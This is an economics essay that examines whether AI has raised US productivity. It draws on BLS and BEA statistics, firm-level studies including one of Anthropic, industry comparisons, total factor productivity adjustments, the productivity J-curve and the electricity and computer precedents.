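*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a newer survey of US executives, still describes adoption as widespread but shallow. The executives reported productivity gains, but the measured gains were smaller. Most of the benefit seemed to come from innovation and higher demand, with less from cutting costs. If so, Hulten's formula may miss some of the benefit, since it includes only cost savings. The firms also mostly rent AI from other companies, so their own capital stock has grown little.

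Anthropic is at the other extreme. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company now produces more code per person, closes more sales per salesperson and processes more contracts. The study followed the same employees over time and found that each person's output rose as they took up new AI tools, so hiring more productive people does not explain the increase. The tools may not have caused all of it, though, because demand for Anthropic's products was rising fast, which makes it easier for salespeople to close deals. Anthropic is also very different from a typical firm, because it builds AI and has reorganised itself around it.

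### Where the gain leaks

Suppose someone who works 40 hours a week spends 10 of them drafting documents, and AI cuts the drafting to 6 hours. That saves 10% of the work week.

| Use of the saved time | Hours |
|---|---|
| Checking the AI's drafts | 1 |
| Longer breaks | 1 |
| Extra drafts that wait for a manager's approval | 1 |
| Extra finished work | 1 |
| Total saved | 4 |

The firm gains one hour's worth of extra finished work, or 2.5%, even though a researcher who timed the drafting would correctly report that it took 40% less time.

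Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Employees therefore build tools to monitor agents, which also takes time. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of employees' interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Skipping checks on the agents' output only postpones the work if somebody has to fix the errors later.

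Workers benefit when they spend the time AI saves on breaks, but GDP leaves out the value of this extra leisure. If they stay at the office, the official figures for hours worked do not fall either. Some studies cited by The Economist find that people work longer in total when they use AI, so leisure may not absorb much of the time saved.

Of the ways gains from faster tasks are lost before they reach national productivity, bottlenecks are the hardest for better models to fix. Agents at Anthropic spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to answer, decide or approve something. By August 2026 they were working six hours for every hour of human work, but adding more agents would help little if they had to wait for the same people. Outside AI companies, the bottleneck is often an expert. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* summarises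 interviews at 58 of Anthropic's business customers. One customer had tried to double the output of its expert reviewers with an automated approval process, and the reviewers resisted so strongly that managers considered offering them gift cards.

In the same interviews, the most valuable uses of AI almost always involved changing processes, roles or reporting lines, which suggests a way around bottlenecks. Handing out licences and waiting rarely worked. Electricity followed a similar pattern in factories. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor helped only a little, and the large gains came decades later, when owners redesigned the floor plan. Brynjolfsson calls the resulting dip and later rise in measured productivity the productivity J-curve. He expects firms to spend $9 or $10 on training, reorganisation and similar investments for every $1 they put into equipment and software.

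Competition can also pass a firm's gain from AI on to its customers. If one translation agency uses AI to cut the cost of a job from $80 to $60 and still charges $100, its profit doubles. Once its rivals do the same, they may undercut one another until the price falls to $80 and the profit returns to $20. Each agency's accounts show lower revenue and the same profit per job as before AI, so an executive might reasonably report no benefit. Customers save $20 per job, but the national statistics will record this gain only if the price index for translation falls along with the price.

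## Looking for AI in the productivity statistics

If AI saves time across the economy, the country should get more output from each hour of work. US output per hour has grown faster since the pandemic than it did in the 2010s. Economists disagree about how much of the faster growth comes from AI, mainly because it began before many people were using AI.

### Output per hour since 2019

The official measure of labor productivity is output per hour in nonfarm businesses, which produce about three-quarters of GDP. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), it grew 2.2% a year between the end of 2019 and the third quarter of 2026, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. Output per hour is now about 5% higher than if growth had stayed at 1.5%. But 2.2% is also the average since 1947, so growth has only returned to its long-run rate.

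| Growth in output per hour | Latest estimate | Earlier estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| 2024 | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2025, annual rate | 4.5% | 4.9%, then 5.2% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 0.8%, then 0.3% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% | None |

Quarterly productivity growth figures change a lot after publication. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) gives the original estimate of 0.8% for the first quarter of this year, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) cut to 0.3% and has since raised to 1.4%. Revisions can change either output or hours worked. In March, the BLS (2026) lowered its figures for hours worked from the spring of 2024 to the autumn of 2025 without changing those for output. This helped raise productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%.

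The estimate of third-quarter productivity growth, 3.6%, will probably be revised up on 8 December. The BLS based it on the October estimate of GDP growth, 3.4%, which the BEA has since raised to 4.3%. If nonfarm businesses account for the whole GDP revision and the estimate of their hours doesn't change, productivity growth would be about 4.8%. Part of the increase would come from the new software prices that helped raise the GDP estimate.

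Year-on-year growth in output per hour is steadier, and it slowed from 2.8% in the first quarter of 2026 to 2.3% in the second and 2.1% in the third, while AI use was spreading quickly. Still, between early 2024 and the third quarter of 2026, businesses increased their output by 7.3% with only a 0.7% increase in hours worked.

### Why total factor productivity looks weaker

Output per hour can rise because companies buy more equipment, so economists also look at total factor productivity (TFP). Ordinary TFP calculations count the machines a company owns, whether or not they are running, and the hours its staff are at work, however busy they are. In a boom, the same people and machines do more, so measured TFP rises even if nobody finds a better method. The San Francisco Fed therefore publishes a quarterly TFP series that subtracts an estimate of this effect, called utilisation.

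With these adjustments, labour productivity and TFP can move in opposite directions. In a hypothetical year, output grows 2% with no increase in hours worked, capital grows 4%, and capital's share of income is 0.4.

| | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | 2.0 |
| Contribution of extra capital (0.4 × 4) | −1.6 |
| TFP growth | 0.4 |
| Effect of busier staff and machines | −0.6 |
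| TFP growth adjusted for utilisation | −0.2 |

US labour productivity has grown solidly in recent years, but TFP has barely grown since a surge just after the pandemic. Fortune (2026) reports that San Francisco Fed researchers see a parallel with the mid-1990s, when labour productivity also began to grow faster than TFP, several years before the full benefits of the internet appeared in the data. They think the US may be in the early stages of an AI boom that will become clear only in retrospect. But a spending boom that never paid off would also raise labour productivity and leave TFP flat, so we can't tell from the parallel which is happening.

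The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Integrated BEA-BLS Industry-Level Production Account, 1997–2024* (April 2026), the longest official comparison, puts TFP growth at 0.60% a year in 2021–24, slightly below the 0.66% of 1997–2021. The economy grew faster in the later period, at 2.7% a year against 2.3%, but this was because people worked more, which raised labour's contribution to growth from 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points. The contribution of computer hardware fell from 0.13 to 0.04 points.

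The 2021–24 figures include 2022, when output per hour fell, and end before most of the data centre boom. The account also covers government, which the BLS measure of nonfarm businesses leaves out. Even with these caveats, it is hard to find an AI effect in TFP up to 2024.

### What else could have raised productivity

In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, written in August 2026 for the Economic Innovation Group, the economist Chad Syverson says AI "perhaps" caused the acceleration in productivity growth. Output per hour grew about 2.2% a year from mid-2022, after the distortions of the pandemic had passed. Spending on AI was then still small relative to the economy, and ChatGPT was not released until that November. AI alone is therefore unlikely to have started the faster growth, though it may be contributing now.

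Syverson's main alternative explanation is that workers changed jobs more often and people founded more businesses during the pandemic. If 5% of workers move from companies where they produce $40 of output an hour to companies where they produce $50, average output per hour rises by 1.25% with no new technology. These moves raise the level of productivity once, so growth should fade when people stop moving.

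A simpler possibility is that productivity has been recovering from a slump. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) attributes the earlier fall in output per hour to the surge in hiring around 2022, and describes the growth since then as "steady, if unspectacular". New employees take time to learn a job. If a company has 100 staff, 10 of them new and half as productive as the others, it produces as much as 95 experienced workers would. If 5 of the 100 are new the next year, it produces as much as 97.5 would, and output per worker rises 2.6%. The gain would reverse if hiring picked up again.

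Capital spending on AI may also explain some of the growth in productivity. When BLS estimated that labour productivity grew 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, ColoradoBiz reported that economists credited AI investment with raising output while hiring slowed. This investment could raise labour productivity before AI helps any customer work faster, because a data centre produces a lot of computing with very few employees. The production account shows little sign of this effect through 2024, but most of the spending came later.

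Timing also limits how much of the 0.7-point acceleration since 2019 AI use could explain. The Economist estimates AI's recent effect at no more than 0.5 points a year, and much of the acceleration came earlier, when fewer people used AI.

In a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo and colleagues similarly conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that came before generative AI spread. Most of their analysis dates from June 2026, so it doesn't cover the strong third quarter. But they think large and lasting effects are likely as companies learn to use AI.

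### The BEA's comparison of industries

National productivity figures combine AI's effect with other influences. If AI is raising productivity, the gains should be largest in the industries that use it most, and several groups of researchers have looked for that pattern.

In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, Tina Highfill and Jon Samuels of the BEA used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much two groups changed after a given date. Using Census Bureau surveys, they classed a sector as AI-intensive if its share of companies using AI in 2022 was in the top quarter. The five such sectors were information, real estate and rental, professional services, company management and education. They compared the 11 industries in those sectors with 50 others, before and after 2021.

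| Average growth a year | 1998–2021 | 2022–23 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, AI-intensive industries | 0.75% | 2.01% | +1.26 |
| TFP, other industries | 0.47% | −0.41% | −0.88 |
| Output per hour, AI-intensive industries | 2.91% | 2.99% | +0.08 |
| Output per hour, other industries | 1.24% | 0.02% | −1.22 |

The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, which is about 2.1 points a year for TFP (1.26 + 0.88) and 1.3 points for output per hour. The TFP estimate is statistically strong, while the estimate for output per hour is weaker.

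Output per hour in the AI-intensive industries hardly accelerated. Nearly all of the 1.3 points comes from a slump in the other industries. The method assumes that the AI-intensive industries would have slumped as much without AI. This is doubtful for 2022 and 2023, because hotels, restaurants and transport companies, which were among the lightest users of AI, were still recovering from the pandemic. By contrast, slightly more than half of the TFP result comes from faster growth in the AI-intensive industries.

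The definition of AI use is also loose. A sector could reach the top group with about 7% of its companies using AI, and the surveys counted companies that had only tested it. If the users produced a fifth of their industries' output, their TFP would have to grow more than 10 percentage points a year faster than it otherwise would have for AI to account for the whole TFP difference. The workplace experiments don't suggest gains that large for whole companies, especially since the surveys cover AI use before ChatGPT had any effect. Digital industries probably differ from the rest in other ways that helped them after the pandemic.

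When Highfill and Samuels classified sectors by AI use in 2018 instead of 2022, the estimates fell to 0.9 points for TFP and 0.55 for output per hour, and neither was distinguishable from zero. The 2018 classification changed only one of the five sectors, replacing education with finance and insurance. The result is fragile because it depends on one sector, and they present it as preliminary.

They also couldn't separate companies that make AI from companies that use it. Economists studying the 1990s separated the producers and users of computers, because rapid progress in making computers could otherwise look like a benefit of using them. The AI-intensive group includes software publishers and cloud companies, so the same confusion is possible here.

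### Why the gains disappear in the total

In the April production account, which used the same classification for 2021–24, TFP grew faster than the national average in nine of the 11 AI-intensive industries. The Bureau of Economic Analysis explicitly does not claim that AI was the cause. On average, these industries also had faster TFP growth before 2021, so the count is weaker evidence of an AI effect than it seems. Real estate's figure may also come partly from a mismatch in how statisticians measure housing prices.

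Losses in some sectors offset gains in others, so national TFP growth did not rise. Compared with 1997–2021, finance and real estate added 0.15 points more to yearly TFP growth, and the broad "other services" group added 0.18 more. Manufacturing went from adding 0.25 points to subtracting 0.05, which offset most of those gains. The information sector, one of the heaviest users of AI, contributed 0.11 points, about the same as its earlier 0.12.

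The BEA's regression also gives every industry equal weight. A 5-point rise in a small industry's TFP growth affects the regression as much as the same rise in an industry twenty times larger, but adds only a twentieth as much to national growth. A strong association across industries can therefore occur with almost no change in national growth.

*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), a Kansas City Fed study, compares quarterly output per hour in each industry with the share of its companies that reported using AI. Between late 2023 and mid-2025, output per hour grew about 2 percentage points a year faster in industries where AI adoption was 10 percentage points higher. Adoption accounted for 19% of the variation in growth between industries, but under 3% of the variation in how much each industry's contribution to national growth had risen since the 2010s.

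Part of the explanation is that the link with growth doesn't account for how fast each industry grew before AI, so an industry that has always grown quickly and also adopted AI early strengthens the link. Changes in contribution do account for earlier growth, but they also depend on an industry's size. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, though manufacturers reported using less AI.

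The gains were also concentrated. Çakır Melek and Miller added up industries' contributions from lowest to highest. Industries that produce about 64% of the economy's value added together contributed nothing, because the gains of some cancelled the losses of others. The remaining industries, led by retail, information, professional services and real estate, supplied the whole increase of about 2.5% a year. Early adoption of a new technology could produce this pattern, but retail uses relatively little AI.

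Retail is also an outlier in Syverson's comparison of sectors. He compared the change in each sector's contribution to productivity growth between 2007–19 and 2019–25 with its AI adoption in 2025. Sectors with more AI tended to improve more, but there are so few sectors that the relationship could be due to chance. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as large and much less likely to be due to chance. Syverson is rightly wary of excluding retail, because the only reason to do so is that it doesn't fit the pattern.

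*Industry-Level Growth, AI Use and the U.S. Postpandemic Recovery*, a St. Louis Fed study by Bass and Leukhina (2025), found faster recent productivity growth both in industries that used more AI and in industries with more college graduates. These are probably often the same industries, because graduates do much of the office work that suits chatbots. Industries with many graduates might have done well after the pandemic for reasons other than AI, such as moving easily to remote work.

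Together, the industry studies make a small AI effect on productivity plausible in some industries, but they don't reliably estimate its size. The evidence that AI explains the national acceleration is weak.

### The productivity J-curve

The productivity J-curve, which Brynjolfsson developed with Syverson and Daniel Rock, could explain why a useful technology might at first seem to have no effect. Measured productivity dips because statisticians count a new office building as output but don't count the reorganisation of a company. Measured productivity later rises above the true figure because the reorganisation helps to produce extra sales but was never recorded as an asset.

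Suppose a company uses $100 of labour and equipment each year, and prices never change. For one year it moves a tenth of these resources from serving customers to reorganising around AI. Afterwards its sales rise to $108. The new way of organising work is now also an input, and its services are worth $6 a year.

| | Before | Reorganising | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $100 | $90 | $108 |
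| New organisation built, unrecorded | $0 | $10 | $0 |
| Recorded inputs | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Services of the new organisation, unrecorded | $0 | $0 | $6 |
| Recorded TFP | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.08 |
| True TFP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.02 |

Recorded TFP falls 10% and then rises 20%, while true TFP rises only 2%. Customers do get $108 of services in the end. The error is treating the whole increase as an improvement that required no investment, when most of it is the return on earlier investment.

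In a real economy, companies reorganise at different times. The dip in measured productivity lasts as long as the investment that statisticians miss outweighs the unrecorded benefits of earlier investment. According to Syverson, the dip can last well over a decade for some technologies, and the total error in measured productivity can exceed 10%. He concludes that weak measured growth would not prove that AI has no effect.

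The size of the error depends on how much companies spend on reorganising, which is poorly known. Suppose spending on AI tools rises by $30 billion in a year, about 0.1% of US GDP. If companies spend $9 on reorganisation for every $1 on tools, as Brynjolfsson expects, $270 billion of new investment goes unrecorded and GDP growth looks about 0.9 points too low. If they spend only $1, the error is 0.1 points. Without better data on that spending, the J-curve is hard to test because it is consistent with almost any disappointing growth figure.

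US output per hour has grown faster since 2022 than it did in the 2010s, so there is no obvious dip in productivity so far. Either something else is hiding the dip, companies have not yet spent enough on reorganisation to cause one, or the US is already past it. Syverson thinks it is too early to know.

### The computer and electricity precedents

Electricity is the standard example of a long delay. *The AI Moment* (Daly 2026) traces it from the discoveries of the 1830s through Edison's commercial lighting in 1879 to the strong productivity growth of 1920–40, which followed the redesign of factories around individual electric motors. Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, thinks AI at many firms is still in the stage before the redesign. Banks, for example, use it to check documents in loan applications but haven't redesigned the process as a whole.

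Productivity gains from computers appeared late partly because the statistics were slow to record them. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In 1995 and 1996 the official figures still showed no acceleration in productivity, but later revisions showed that it had begun before 1995. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, distrusted the figures because companies were investing heavily and telling the Fed about real savings, such as trucking firms using satellite positioning to avoid driving empty. He turned out to be right, which is a good reason not to treat preliminary productivity figures as final.

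Highfill and Samuels recount that economists took about 13 years after Solow's remark to agree on what computers had done. By then the BEA had begun to count software as investment, and BLS had improved its prices for computer equipment. Their conclusion only partly fits the J-curve. They found that making computers and related equipment was the main source of TFP growth from the mid-1990s to the early 2000s. Making and investing in this equipment accounted for more than a quarter of economic growth, but there was limited evidence of wider productivity gains among its users. An AI boom that followed the same course would raise productivity first at chipmakers, cloud companies and AI laboratories, and might raise it much less at law firms and hospitals.

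### The claim that the gains are visible

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times that AI's effect had finally appeared in the statistics. The US government had just cut its estimate of job growth in 2025, while output still looked strong, so each worker must have produced more. He estimated that productivity had grown about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade, and suggested that the US was moving from the J-curve's investment phase to the phase in which the investment produces returns.

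Part of this argument has held up well. In March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) revised down its figures for hours worked, and businesses have continued to expand with hardly any extra labour. But the evidence on output has weakened. The Bureau of Economic Analysis now estimates that GDP grew at an annual rate of only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, and BLS puts productivity growth for the year at 2.3%, well below the 3.2% of 2024, when fewer companies used AI. If companies were starting to benefit from AI in 2025, it is odd that productivity growth slowed.

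Sceptics can accept that AI saves time and still doubt that it has raised national productivity much. Daly said in February that most studies had found little sign of a significant AI effect on national productivity, and that even companies that called AI useful reported few transformative gains. The same month, Çakır Melek and Miller found growth that was too concentrated and too weakly related to AI use to support Brynjolfsson's reading. Hours would also be low if companies had become reluctant to hire.

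Strong productivity growth of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 has given Brynjolfsson's side better evidence, particularly if BLS revises the figure upward. But one quarter is not enough, since growth was even stronger in the third quarter of 2025 and then fell to 1.2%.

Syverson, who helped to develop the J-curve, is more cautious than Brynjolfsson. He thinks the longer the acceleration lasts, the more plausible it becomes that AI is an important cause. He also notes that the current growth rate of 2.2%, instead of 1.5%, would make GDP per person about 7% higher after ten years, but is still below the nearly 3% a year at which productivity grew in the boom of 1995–2004.

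### What would tell the explanations apart

Each explanation implies a different pattern in data that the agencies already publish or could collect.

| Explanation | Output per hour | TFP adjusted for utilisation | Industries that gain most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job changes and new businesses | Faster for a few years, then slower | The same | Those with the most job changes and new firms |
| Slow hiring | Falls back when hiring recovers | Little change | Those that cut hiring most |
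| Spending on equipment | Rises while investment lasts | Little change | Those that own the new equipment |
| Time saved with AI | Keeps rising as use spreads | Rises | Heavy users of AI, after they adopt it |
| The J-curve | Weak, then strong | Too low, then too high | Those that reorganised, some years later |

National figures alone will take a long time to show which pattern is right. Since early 2024, quarterly growth in output per hour has typically differed from its average by about 1.5 points. With that much noise, an economist would need roughly nine years of data to be fairly confident that AI had raised growth by half a point a year. A rise of two points would stand out within a year. The present statistics can therefore rule out a very large effect much more easily than confirm a modest one.

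Industry data could give an answer sooner if researchers measured AI use better. Highfill and Samuels want the Census Bureau to publish data for more detailed industries and keep its survey questions the same from year to year. Some of its surveys have asked whether companies use AI a lot or a little, but not consistently enough for the answers to be useful. With better data, researchers could check whether productivity rises more where AI does more of the work, and whether the gains begin after adoption. Gains that begin after adoption would be much better evidence of AI's effect than the fact that fast-growing industries use AI.

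To show whether AI is raising productivity across the economy, the statistics would have to separate the industries that use AI from those that produce it. If productivity rose only at software and cloud companies, the AI industry would be growing efficiently, but the rest of the economy would not yet be benefiting. Faster TFP growth in insurance, law or health care than before 2022 would be more convincing evidence of a wider benefit. Testing the J-curve would also require figures for spending on retraining and reorganisation, which statistical agencies don't collect in a usable form.

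The next annual update of the production account should add 2025, the first year in which the data centre boom was unmistakable in national investment. The full effect of the coding agents that spread in 2026 won't be visible until the following update.
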